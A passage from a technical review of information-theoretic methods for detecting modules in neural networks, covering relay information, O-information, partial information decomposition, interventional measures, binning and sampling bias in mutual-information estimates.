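This conclusion applies to groups of single units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looked for modules after applying a learned linear map to the activity, so that each module could be a set of weighted combinations of units. The learned maps separated the tasks more clearly than random maps or maps fitted to shuffled labels. The ordinary digit network might have modules of this kind too. It might also divide the task by something other than digit, for example by detecting loops and strokes that several digits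 share. Each module would then seem to serve many functions if the digits were used as labels.

### Do groups with high relay information matter?

If a group relays information that the network uses, disabling the group should cause errors. Hintze and Adami tested this by setting hidden units' activities to zero and measuring how much worse the network became at recognising each digit. They chose zero because it comes closest to removing the unit. Fixing the activity at 1 would have no effect on a unit that is always at 1, even if the network relies on that constant signal.

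Larger groups tend to relay more information, and disabling them tends to do more damage, so size alone could explain a correlation between relay information and damage. To separate the two effects, a regression included both group size and relay information as predictors of damage. Relay information explained at least 75 per cent of the variance in damage in the composite network and at least 45 per cent in the ordinary one, and it had a much stronger influence than size.

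The result for the ordinary network shows that relay information can be useful even when there are no clean modules. It is therefore weak evidence of modularity, because a group can relay a lot of information and cause many errors when disabled whether or not it has its own subtask.

### Larger networks

On a desktop computer, the greedy search took about 30 seconds for all ten digits, compared with about 24 hours for the exhaustive search. Hintze and Adami estimate that the greedy search could analyse a network of 1,000 units in 24 hours. This is roughly consistent with their timings, because searching a layer of 1,000 units requires 500,500 evaluations, which would take about 20 hours at the speed of the 20-unit search.

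This estimate assumes that an evaluation takes no longer in a larger layer. It also ignores the need for more data, because a larger layer has far more possible states and a fixed set of images covers a smaller fraction of them. Hintze and Adami also expect more failures in networks with a lot of redundancy, which is likely in large layers. They tested only fully connected networks with a single hidden layer.

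### Later uses

In *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023) used relay information to study how dropout affects the way hidden units divide the task. They trained 100 networks to classify digits at each of several dropout rates, again with 20 hidden units, and calculated each unit's importance for each digit. They combined these scores into a measure of smearing, which is high when the same units are important for many digits.

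Dropout increased smearing over a wide range of rates. Networks with less smearing were more robust to adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Dropout improved robustness only slightly, at rates between about 0.035 and 0.05, and reduced it at higher rates.

The correlation was measured across all the networks together, so it does not establish that modularity makes networks harder to fool. High dropout rates increased smearing and reduced robustness, so dropout could produce the correlation even if smearing did no harm. The study also used only one dataset and networks with one hidden layer.

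Sardar and colleagues also measured how strongly each weight affected the error on each digit, then calculated how much different digits relied on the same weights. This overlap had a correlation of only 0.08 with smearing, so whether digits shared weights was almost unrelated to whether they shared hidden units.

*Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) develops a closely related measure for single units. A unit's vulnerability is the information it provides about the correct class when all other units in its layer are known. In a perfect classifier, this equals the unit's relay information, because both are then the uncertainty about the class that remains once the other units are known. Measuring a whole layer takes only one evaluation per unit.

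The researchers sum these values over the layer and divide by the total information the layer carries about the class. The result is the average number of units that are each essential to a piece of information. By our calculation, it is 2 for the XOR network with one unit per subtask and about 1.23 for the AND network.

Gutknecht and colleagues tested the measure on digit classifiers with several hidden layers, three of which had five units each. The units had only eight possible levels of activity, so the researchers could calculate entropies without reducing the activity further. They then set each unit in these three layers to zero, one at a time. Removing units with higher vulnerability tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over all three layers and between 0.47 and 0.83 within each layer. Common measures of a unit's importance, such as the size of its weights,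 mostly failed to predict the loss of accuracy.

They also trained networks while silencing one randomly chosen unit in a layer at each step. This reduced the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold, with almost no change in accuracy. Disabling a unit in such a layer lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 per cent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 per cent in ordinary networks.

A unit with a vulnerability of zero can still be indispensable. The other units carry enough information to make up for its loss, but the weights in the following layers are fixed after training and may not be set up to use that information. In the AND network with two left copies, suppose the output unit gives a weight of 0.5 to each copy and 1 to the right unit, with a threshold of 1.25. The network is perfect and each copy relays nothing. If either copy is disabled, the total for two objects falls to 1.5, which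 still passes the threshold. With a threshold of 1.75, the network is just as accurate before the damage, but afterwards it never answers yes.

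## What do synergy and redundancy reveal that pairwise measures miss?

Clustering by correlation compares hidden units two at a time, and many rankings of units compare one unit with one label. Some dependencies among three or more variables don't show up in any pair. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with an example like the XOR of L and R.

Under XOR, all the information L and R give about the output Y is synergy, meaning it is available only from several variables taken together. Redundancy is the opposite, information that several variables each carry on their own. Two exact copies of a unit are fully redundant.

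### A single number for the balance

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced the O-information, which is positive when redundancy dominates a set of variables and negative when synergy does. For n variables it is

Ω = (n − 2)H(X) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)]

where H(X) is the entropy of all the variables together and H(X₋ⱼ) is the entropy of all of them except Xⱼ. For L, R and their AND, the joint entropy is 2 bits, because L and R determine Y. L and Y together have an entropy of 1.5 bits, as do R and Y. The formula gives 2 + (1 − 1.5) + (1 − 1.5) + (0.811 − 2) = −0.189.

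Ω is also the difference C − B between two measures of overall dependence. The total correlation C is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. The binding entropy B is the joint entropy minus the sum of the uncertainties that remain about each variable when all the others are known.

| Variables | C | B | Ω = C − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and two copies of it | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| L, R and L XOR R | 1 | 2 | −1 |
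| L, R and L AND R | 0.811 | 1 | −0.189 |

For two variables, Ω is always zero. For three, it equals I(L;Y) − I(L;Y|R), which for AND is 0.311 − 0.5 = −0.189. This is close to zero because L and R each give some information about Y on their own. For n yes-or-no variables, Ω lies between −(n − 2) and n − 2. Rosas and colleagues prove that only n copies of the same fair coin reach the maximum, and only a generalised XOR reaches the minimum. In a generalised XOR, all but one of the variables are independent fair coins, and the last is their parity.

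### What the balance leaves out

If a set of variables consists of independent groups, its O-information is the sum of the groups' values. Suppose A, B and C are independent fair bits, and a hidden layer has three units that each hold A and three that hold B, C and B XOR C. The first group contributes 1 bit and the second −1, so the layer's O-information is 0, the same as for six independent units. We therefore can't use this value to detect that the layer contains two groups or to find which units belong to each.

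Testing smaller sets would help in this case. Of the 20 possible sets of three units, one scores +1, one scores −1 and the other 18 score 0. But no such search would find the modules in a layer with two copies of L and two copies of R, because every set of units from that layer scores 0. Ordinary correlation finds both pairs. The O-information therefore supplements pairwise measures but can't replace them.

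It also misses how the network merges the subtasks if we include only the hidden units. A hidden unit's activity depends on its incoming weights, not on what the next layer does with it. A layer with one unit for L and one for R has the same activity whether the network computes AND, OR or XOR. The merging rule relates these units to the output, so the output has to be among the variables. Adding the output gives −0.189 for AND and OR, and −1 for XOR.

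O-information also depends on which layer is measured. In the extra layer of a divided XOR network, the O-information among the OR unit, the AND unit and the output is only −0.38, because much of the merging has already happened.

Even with the output included, the O-information doesn't show whether a network has modules. We calculated it for the two hand-built networks that solve L AND R:

| Network | Hidden units only | Hidden units and output |
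|---|---|---|
| 16 units, separate left and right modules | −0.07 | −1.53 |
| 64 whole-pattern units, no such modules | −0.005 | −1.45 |

Synergy dominates to almost the same degree in both networks. In the first, the output depends jointly on the two modules. In the second, an observer must know the state of all 64 units to be sure that the answer is no.

Another limitation is that the O-information treats the output like any other variable. If three hidden units copy a pixel that is irrelevant to the task, they and the output together still score +1. The redundancy-synergy index adds up the information that each unit gives about the class and subtracts the information that they give together, so it is 0 here. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) proves that the index and the O-information agree for three variables but generally differ for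 more.

### Splitting the information about an answer

A balance of zero can mean no redundancy and no synergy, or equal amounts of both. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a method that separates them, now known as partial information decomposition. It starts from a target, such as the output Y, and some sources, such as the left and right units. With two sources, it divides their information about the target into four parts: redundant, unique to the left unit, unique to the right unit, and synergistic. These must satisfy three equations:

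- I(L;Y) = redundant + unique to L
- I(R;Y) = redundant + unique to R
- I(L,R;Y) = redundant + unique to L + unique to R + synergistic

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so the method needs a separate definition of one of them. Williams and Beer define redundancy. For each value y of the target, they measure how much each source X reduces the surprise of that value on average:

I(Y=y; X) = Σₓ p(x|y) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

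They take the smaller of the two sources' results for each y, and average these minima over all values of the target.

Under AND, the answer is yes in a quarter of cases. L is true in all of them, and learning this raises the probability of yes from 1/4 to 1/2 (1 bit). When the answer is no, L is false in two thirds of cases, and learning this raises the probability of no from 3/4 to 1 (0.415 bits). In the other third, L is true, and learning this lowers the probability of no to 1/2 (−0.585 bits). The average for no is about 0.08 bits. R gives the same amounts, so the redundancy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.08 ≈ 0.311 bits. This is all the information that either unit has about the answer, so neither has any unique information. Together the units give 0.811 bits, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

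The result looks odd, because each module solves its own subtask perfectly and neither can do the other's. But the target was the final answer, and the two modules are equally informative about it. The division becomes visible if we use the subtask labels as targets instead, one at a time:

| Target | Redundant | Unique to left unit | Unique to right unit | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L AND R | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
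| L XOR R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.311 bits of redundancy also don't mean that one module could replace the other. L and R are independent, so the two units share no information. The measure compares only how much information each unit provides about each answer.

Synergy can also occur within a module, as in the four-unit retina network, where units a and b together compute L and units c and d together compute R. The table gives the synergy of three pairs under Williams and Beer's measure.

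| Pair | Synergy about L AND R | Synergy about L |
|---|---|---|
| a and b (both left) | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| a and c (one on each side) | 0.13 | 0 |
| c and d (both right) | 0.19 | 0 |

When the target is the final answer, units from the same module have only slightly more synergy than units from different modules. Two units with high synergy could be contributing to the same subtask or to different ones. Using L as the target makes the distinction clear, but as with relay information, the investigator has to guess the subtask first.

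### Why rival measures disagree

The finding that neither module has unique information under AND depends on Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy. *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano, 2026) defines synergy rather than redundancy. It uses one model in which the target depends only on the first source and another in which it depends only on the second. Synergy is the distance from the true distribution to the closest weighted blend of the two. By our calculation, the synergy for AND is then about 0.27 bits, so the three equations above give 0.23 bits of unique information for each module and 0.08 bits of redundancy.

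Both measures give a redundancy minus synergy of −0.189, the same as the O-information. They must agree because, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains, this difference depends only on ordinary mutual information. The measures disagree only on the amount of redundancy and synergy that cancels in the subtraction.

The review *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus on which is best. Researchers have proposed many properties that a measure of redundancy should have, but some contradict each other, so no measure can have them all.

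Much of the dispute concerns the two-bit copy, in which the sources are two independent bits and the target consists of both. In the retina task, the target would be the pair (L, R). Intuitively, each unit should provide one unique bit, but Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that their measure of redundancy is not fully satisfactory and proposed another.

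Liardi and colleagues trace the disagreement to two ways of describing the target. If the target is a pair of bits, one copied from each source, redundancy between independent sources makes little sense. But we could also treat the target as a single variable with four values, A, B, C and D, which each source narrows down to two. The two descriptions suggest different answers, but they should give the same result because information measures normally don't depend on the names of the values.

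A second disagreement is over whether the parts can be negative. Williams and Beer's measure guarantees that they never are, which makes them easier to interpret. Some later measures allow negative parts, interpreted as misinformation. For AND, the −0.585 bits that a true L gives about the answer no would be an example. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) shows that one well-defined decomposition for two sources can't be extended to more sources under Williams and Beer's scheme while keeping every part non-negative.

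The number of parts also limits the decomposition's practical use. Information from two sources splits into 4 parts, from three into 18, from four into 166 and from six into nearly 8 million. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes the full decomposition as intractable for six or more sources. Researchers can instead average over small sets of units or use a summary such as the O-information. Riedl and Rosas recommend choosing a measure to suit the data and the question, since none is best for every purpose.

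### Synergy across the layers of a digit classifier

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, used the O-information to compare the layers of digit classifiers. They trained 20 networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, on MNIST to at least 96 per cent accuracy. They recorded each unit's total input before the ReLU on the 10,000 test images and included the class label among the variables.

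In each layer, the researchers looked for the group of units with the lowest O-information (the most synergy) and the group with the highest (the most redundancy). They tested all 38,760 groups of six units in each layer and built larger groups by adding one unit at a time. Redundancy dominated in the first hidden layer and synergy in the last. They suggest that the first layer detects general features, such as edges, that many digits share, while the last layer specialises in distinguishing the classes.

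Clauw and colleagues estimated entropy with a Gaussian copula, which limits what this result can show. The method gives every variable a bell-shaped distribution, then applies the entropy formula for jointly Gaussian variables, which depends only on the correlations between pairs. It can detect some kinds of synergy, such as when two uncorrelated units predict the label better together than either does alone. But it can't detect the clearest case that pairwise measures miss. L, R and their XOR have no pairwise correlations, so the estimate would be 0 instead of −1. They also don't explain how they converted the ten class labels, which have no natural order, into a Gaussian variable.

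They then tested whether the synergistic units matter. Disabling units in a trained network can cause errors just because the later layers were never trained on such activity. To avoid this, they reset the weights to their starting values and retrained only the most synergistic groups, with the other units frozen. This reduced accuracy less than retraining units chosen at random or by either of two estimates of each unit's own mutual information with the class. Both estimates did about as well as random choice.

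This is some evidence that a good set of units can't be chosen one unit at a time. But retraining measures what the chosen units can learn, which may differ from what they did in the original network, and it doesn't show that they form a module. We would expect synergy in the last layer if the network combines separate subtask answers there, but the hand-built network without modules has almost as much synergy as the one with them.

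### Dropout, damage and learning several tasks

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) used partial information decomposition to study how training affects synergy. Their simplest networks were feedforward classifiers with two yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of ten ReLU units. Some learned XOR, and others learned to copy the first input and ignore the second. The researchers trained ten networks per setting, with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

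For each pair of units in a layer, they took the joint state of the whole next layer as the target and sorted activities into three levels. They defined redundancy as the smaller of the two units' individual mutual information values with the target, and synergy as the pair's joint mutual information with the target minus the larger individual value. They averaged both quantities over all pairs and divided them by the total mutual information. Williams and Beer's measure gave consistent results.

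Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks, which fits Lange and colleagues' earlier conclusion that dropout makes units within a cluster behave alike. Dropout also reduced the information that copying networks took from the irrelevant input, while XOR networks, which need both inputs, kept the information from both.

The researchers then disabled units one after another, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic units first reduced performance more, especially under XOR. After training with dropout, copying networks could lose more than half their units before performance suffered, but XOR networks remained sensitive to losing synergistic units.

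This definition of synergy partly explains why, because for two units it equals the information lost if the observer no longer knows the less informative one. A unit with many near-copies in its layer therefore scores low, and the network can usually do without it. Like relay information, the score reflects how hard a unit is to replace rather than whether it has its own subtask.

Proca and colleagues also trained agents in a simulated arena, where they learned by trial and error to choose a direction based on the types of barriers around them. The agents' feedforward networks became more synergistic when the task changed from an XOR of two barriers to an XOR of three, although they never learned the harder task perfectly. Synergy did not increase when the rule stayed the same and only the distance to the reward grew.

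A third set of experiments used recurrent networks with ten hidden units. Each network learned two decision tasks that required reporting the stronger of two signals. The two tasks took their signals either from the same group of inputs or from different groups. Networks that learned the tasks in alternation had more synergy when the groups differed. When the groups differed, networks that learned one task after the other had less synergy and were less accurate than those that alternated, partly because they forgot the first task.

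Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy helps networks integrate different sources of information and learn several tasks. A network could handle two tasks by giving each its own units, which they associate with unique information, or by using the same units for both, which they associate with synergy. On this view, higher synergy suggests less modularity.

Their measure doesn't reliably distinguish these possibilities, because it has the same problem with the two-bit copy as Williams and Beer's. Suppose a layer has five units that signal L and five that signal R, and the next layer copies them all. An L unit and an R unit each share 1 bit with the next layer, and together they share 2 bits. The measure counts this as 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, with no unique information. This applies to 25 of the 45 pairs, so the average synergy is about 0.56 bits. If all ten units had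 signalled L, the average would have been zero. Learning a second task with a separate module can therefore increase measured synergy. The results with several tasks are compatible with either shared units or a separate module for each task.

It is also unclear how synergy varies between layers. In a preliminary analysis of the feedforward networks, Proca and colleagues found that synergy was highest between the input and the first hidden layer. This seems to conflict with the finding of Clauw and colleagues that the first layer is mostly redundant, but Proca and colleagues measured information about the next layer's activity, while Clauw and colleagues measured information about the class label. Proca and colleagues also caution that they did not control for layer size, which matters because two inputs form only one pair and ten hidden units form 45. In language models, Riedl and Rosas measured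 how pairs of components predict their own later activity, and found that synergy was highest in the middle layers while redundancy dominated in the early and late ones.

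## When does shared information mislead about modules?

Two groups of hidden units can share information even if neither affects the other. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall et al., 2022) gives the example of a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in an image, using a completely separate module for each count. Because ducks cast shadows, images with many ducks tend to have many shadows, so the activities of the two modules share information. The image is a common cause, or confounder, of both modules' activity.

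The same can happen in the retina task. Suppose L and R are each true half the time but agree in 90 per cent of images, because objects tend to appear on both sides together. A unit that signals L and a unit that signals R then share 0.53 bits of information, even with no connection between them.

Common causes can also produce the wrong clusters. In the four-unit retina network, units a and b compute L, and units c and d compute R. If the two sides agree with probability p and the patterns are otherwise random, the absolute correlation is 1/3 between two units on the same side and |2p − 1|/3 between units on opposite sides. For p ≥ 0.5, the correct grouping has a Q of 1/(4p − 1) − 0.5, which falls from 0.5 when the sides are independent (p = 0.5) to 0 at p = 0.75 and −0.12 at p = 0.9. Above p = 0.75, a search for the highest Q would put all four units in one cluster, although the network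 has not changed.

### Decorrelating the inputs

One remedy is to measure the trained network on inputs in which the subtasks are independent. In the retina task, this only requires pairing left halves with right halves at random. Over all such pairs, a unit that receives input only from left pixels shares exactly 0 bits of information with a unit that receives input only from right pixels, and the correct grouping has a Q of 0.5 again.

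The remedy also corrects the measure of how much information a module shares with the final answer. Under AND, when the two sides agree 90 per cent of the time, the left unit shares 0.76 bits with the output, compared with 0.31 bits on independent inputs. The figure is higher in the correlated data because L helps to predict R.

However, the investigator must know the subtasks in advance and be able to recombine their inputs. This is easy for two digits placed side by side, but separating ducks from their shadows would require editing the photographs. The network might also respond to the edited images in ways it never does to ordinary ones.

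Two units can share information because they have common causes inside the network, even when the inputs are decorrelated. In a divided XOR network, the OR unit and the AND unit in the extra layer both receive signals from both modules. They share 0.12 bits of information on independent inputs, although neither sends signals to the other.

A lack of shared information also does not show that a network has modules. In the 64-unit network that recognises whole patterns, any two hidden units share only about 0.00002 bits on the full set of patterns.

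### Why conditioning on the input removes too much

Conditioning on the input might seem better, since the input is the common cause. For an input A and two hidden units B and C, the conditional mutual information I(B;C|A) excludes whatever B and C share only because both depend on A.

In a network without noise, conditioning on A removes all the information that B and C share. The input fixes the activity of every unit, so once A is known, no uncertainty about C remains for B to reduce. I(B;C|A) is therefore zero whether or not B sends C a signal.

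CallumMcDougall and colleagues use arithmetic to illustrate the problem. Suppose A is a number, B is A divided by three, and C is A plus B. If A is 12, B is 4 and C is 16. The calculation of C uses B, even though anyone who knows A could work out both values. Mutual information measures what an ideal observer could infer, and an ideal observer who knows A would not need B to infer C.

### Setting a unit's activity

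Their solution is to break the link between B and the input. An investigator first runs the network normally and records how often B takes each value. The investigator then runs it again, overwriting B with values drawn from this distribution at random, and records how C responds. (Ablation also overwrites activity, but usually with one fixed value.) The proposed measure is

I(B:C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(B=b)) log₂ [P(c | do(B=b)) / P(c)]

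where the sum runs over all values b of B and c of C. The do-operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. As *Directed Information* (2026) explains, do(B=b) replaces whatever normally determines B with the value b and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

Suppose A is a single pixel that is on half the time, and B copies it. If C copies B, C follows B when we set B at random, and the formula gives 1 bit. If C copies A directly, changing B has no effect on C, and the formula gives 0 bits. The recorded activity is identical in both networks, because A, B and C always have the same value.

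The measure resembles information flow, which Ay and Polani proposed in 2008. By the definition in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021), the two differ only in the denominator, where information flow replaces P(c), the frequency of c in normal operation, with the average frequency of c under the interventions. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes a further version that also sets other variables to chosen values and averages over those values, drawing B from the distribution it has once the other variables are set. The table compares the measures for four ways of computing C when B normally copies A. The version that sets other variables would give zero in every row, because setting A would also fix B. The last column therefore uses a variant that sets A and B independently,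 each with its usual frequencies.

| C computes | Recorded I(B;C) | Formula above | Information flow | Variant with A and B set independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| A XOR B | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

The formula fails in the last row. Normally A and B are always equal, so C is never on and P(c) for that response is zero. When we set B at random, C turns on half the time, and the formula divides by zero. Information flow avoids this but misses the effect, because C is equally likely to be on whichever value B has. Setting A and B independently reveals the full bit, just as conditioning on R revealed the left module's contribution to an XOR output.

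Choosing what else to set is harder in a larger network. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) states that measuring a direct effect requires setting enough other sources to block all the indirect paths. Setting all the other direct inputs to C is sufficient, but if C has 100 on-off inputs, the other 99 have 2⁹⁹ possible combinations.

Interventions and decorrelated inputs can give the same result. In the retina network whose two sides agree 90 per cent of the time, the information flow from the left unit to an AND output is 0.31 bits, equal to the ordinary mutual information measured on independent inputs. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) proves a similar equality for a causal model with independent factors. The formula from CallumMcDougall and colleagues gives 0.43 bits, because its denominator depends on how often the output is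 yes in the correlated data.

### Doubts and related tests

CallumMcDougall and colleagues say they arrived at their formula by intuition, and they give no proof. They had checked it only on a simple coin-toss thought experiment. They were most uncertain about which values to give B and how often to use each, and they didn't know how to treat modules that span several layers and send information in both directions.

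They suggested turning this formula into a measure of modularity by dividing the network in two in every possible way and measuring how much information the halves exchange. The division with the least exchange gives the modules, and the modularity score is the ratio of the average exchange across all divisions to this minimum. The score needs a correction for very small groups, which exchange little information simply because of their size, but they did not specify one. The score is also undefined in the clearest case of modularity, when two modules exchange no information, because the minimum is then zero.

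Units in the same layer of a feedforward network never send each other signals. In the four-unit retina network, the flow from a to b is zero, and so is the flow from a to c, even though a and b belong to the same module. Interventions therefore can't group the units within a layer, but they can test whether two candidate modules stay separate across layers.

The contributions of single units need not add up to their joint contribution either. Ordinary mutual information obeys a chain rule, under which the information from two sources equals the information from one plus the additional information from the other. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that information flow need not obey this rule. Suppose B₁ and B₂ both copy A, and C is on if either of them is. Setting B₁ and B₂ jointly, to the values they normally take together, gives a flow of 1 bit. But the flow from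 B₁ alone is 0.31 bits and the flow from B₂ with B₁ set is 0.5 bits, a total of 0.81. The paper proposes an alternative that satisfies the chain rule and doesn't require intervention, but leaves extending it to more general networks for later work.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the formula from CallumMcDougall and colleagues on a trained network. The closest experiment is an earlier one by Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*. They replaced the activities in one layer with independent random values, spread evenly over the possible range, and measured the mutual information between that layer and the next, a quantity they call effective information. Since the random values have no common cause with anything else in the network, any information they share with the next layer must come from their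 effect on it.

For a single connection to a sigmoid unit, effective information peaked at a weight of about 2.7. Effective information was lower for larger weights because they pushed the unit to the ends of its range, where changes in the input hardly change its output. The connection with the largest weight in a network therefore doesn't necessarily have the highest effective information.

Mattsson and colleagues also measured small classifiers during training and found that effective information changed most when the error was falling fastest. One network classified irises from four measurements, and the other sorted 5 × 5 pixel images of digits into five classes. Their hidden layers had only five or six units, but the researchers used 10 million random samples each time they measured effective information and warned that wider layers might need many more.

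These results show that the approach is feasible in very small networks, but not whether it finds modules, because the researchers did not look for subtasks. Their random values also include combinations of activity that the data may never produce, whereas CallumMcDougall and colleagues at least keep each value of B at its usual frequency.

### Activity with many possible values

The examples so far used on-off units, but a unit whose activity varies continuously can carry far more information than the network uses. Suppose a hidden unit gives the eight retina pixels weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. Each of the 256 patterns then produces a different total. If the unit's activation function is strictly increasing, an observer who can read the activity exactly can work out the whole pattern, and from it L, R and the correct answer.

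These weights are typical in this respect. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes that, with random starting weights, invertible activation functions and infinite precision, any two different inputs produce different activities with probability one. Measured by mutual information, every unit therefore contains the answer to every subtask, even in an untrained network. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between input and activity is generally infinite.

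Researchers therefore usually divide the range of activity into bins and treat all values in a bin as equal, so the result depends on the bins. If a unit's activity is L + 0.1R, two bins with a boundary at 0.5 give 1 bit about L and none about R, while bins 0.05 wide give 1 bit about each. The same unit could look like part of a left module with the first set of bins and like a mixture of the two sides with the second.

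This problem was central to a dispute about how networks learn. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) studied networks that sorted 4,096 equally likely patterns into two classes. To estimate information, it divided each unit's activity into 30 equal bins. Information about the input first rose during training, then fell in a long second phase called compression. Supporters of the information bottleneck theory behind this work argued that compression helps a network classify new inputs correctly.

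Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced this result with tanh units, whose activity levels off at −1 and 1. With ReLU units, which have no upper limit, they found no compression. They traced the difference to the bins. As its weights grow, a tanh unit's activities move towards the two ends of its range. The activities still differ from one another, but most fall into the two outermost bins, so the estimate drops towards 1 bit.

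Saxe and colleagues then spaced the bins evenly along the unit's total input instead of its activity, which made the bins narrower near the ends of the tanh range. Compression disappeared in most layers. At the computer's full precision, the information in most layers stayed throughout training at 12 bits, the maximum for 4,096 patterns.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explained that the binned estimates track how closely activities cluster. When activities for inputs of the same class move closer together, more of them fall into the same bin and the estimate drops. The researchers also trained networks with a little random noise in every hidden unit, which makes the true mutual information finite, and found that it tracked the same clustering. Small amounts of noise hardly affected classification accuracy on MNIST, but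 estimating the information took many samples. For the network with 4,096 patterns, their theory required 4 billion samples to guarantee a modestly accurate estimate, though about 4 million were enough in practice.

*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fitted the bins to the distribution of activity, so that a few very high values would not force all the others into one bin, and again reported compression. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed the conflicting studies and concluded that the estimates often describe the geometry of the activities rather than a loss of information. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) likewise describes compression as dependent on the activation function and the estimation method.

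Most of the dispute concerned information about the input, but bin width also affects information about the class. Geiger illustrates this with 512 points in four equally common classes, each forming its own cluster. When the bins are very wide, nearly all the points fall in the same bin, which gives almost no information about the class. Bins that separate the clusters give the full 2 bits, as do bins so narrow that nearly every point has its own.

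Binned information is most useful for finding modules when the bins match differences that the next layer can use. If the unit with activity L + 0.1R feeds only a steep threshold unit that switches at 0.5, the small contribution from R has no effect and the two wide bins are appropriate. But another layer might amplify that contribution, so it is worth repeating the analysis with several bin widths and setting the activity to different values within a bin to see whether the output changes.

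### Too many patterns for the data

Reducing each unit to two levels, as Hintze and Adami did in their relay study, keeps the information finite. But 20 units then have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns, and the MNIST training set has only 60,000 images, so at least 94 per cent of the patterns never occur and many of the others may occur only once. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats finite information as not enough for a reliable estimate, which also depends on the number of units and samples.

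Goldfeld and colleagues measured the entropy of each layer's activity patterns in a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Even with only two bins per unit, the entropy was close to the maximum of 13.3 bits for 10,000 images, so almost every image had its own pattern.

The usual estimate of mutual information comes from counting how often each pattern occurs with each class and putting these frequencies into the formula. With limited data, it tends to be too high. Mutual information can't be negative, so chance associations raise the estimate above zero even if the pattern and the class are unrelated. Suppose a unit is on for two of four images, and two of the four have the label yes. If we assign the labels at random, they match the unit's activity, or its opposite, a third of the time. The estimate is 1 bit in those cases and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.33 bits even though the unit has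 no real information about the label.

For larger samples, a standard approximation for the average excess when pattern and class are unrelated is

(K − 1)(M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where K is the number of patterns that occur, M the number of classes and N the number of images. Ten two-level units have 1,024 possible patterns. If all of them occur, ten classes and 60,000 images give

(1,023 × 9) / (2 × 60,000 × 0.693) ≈ 0.11 bits

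If only 100 patterns occur, the excess is about 0.01 bits. If we count all the possible patterns of 20 units, the formula gives 113 bits, which is impossible because the class has an entropy of only 3.32 bits. The approximation doesn't apply in that case because it requires several images for each combination of pattern and class.

A simple control, like the shuffled activities used to check a clustering, is to shuffle the class labels among the images and repeat the estimate. The average estimate over many shuffles is the amount due to chance. The table shows approximate results for 60,000 images in ten equally common classes. In the first two rows, all 1,024 patterns occur about equally often.

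| Hidden units | True labels | Shuffled labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, unrelated to the class | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 10 units that determine the class | 3.32 | 0.11 | 3.21 |
| 20 units, a different pattern for every image | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |

The control shows that the estimate in the first row is due to chance. It also shows that the estimate in the last row is uninformative, since any assignment of labels would give the same value. But subtracting the shuffled average can overcorrect. In the second row, each pattern occurs with only one class, so the original estimate had almost no upward bias, and subtracting 0.11 bits makes it too low. Shuffling is therefore better for testing whether there is any information than for measuring how much.

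If the data contain every input that matters, as with the 256 retina patterns, the frequencies have no sampling error. Treating the 60,000 training images as the complete set of inputs would also remove sampling error, but then 20 units that give every image its own pattern would carry all the information about randomly assigned labels, and that information would not help label a new image.

Sampling can also make estimates of relay information too low. Relay information depends on how uncertain the answer remains once the activity of the other units is known. If those units have a different pattern for every image in the sample, each pattern appears with only one answer, so no uncertainty seems to remain. The group then seems to relay nothing, even if the network depends on it.

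To test for this, an investigator can shuffle labels only among images that produce the same activity pattern in the other units. Shuffling all the labels doesn't work, because it also breaks the link between the answer and the other units. If every image produces a different pattern, no labels can be shuffled, and the investigator needs more images or a smaller set of units.

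## How can one test that a candidate module does its subtask?

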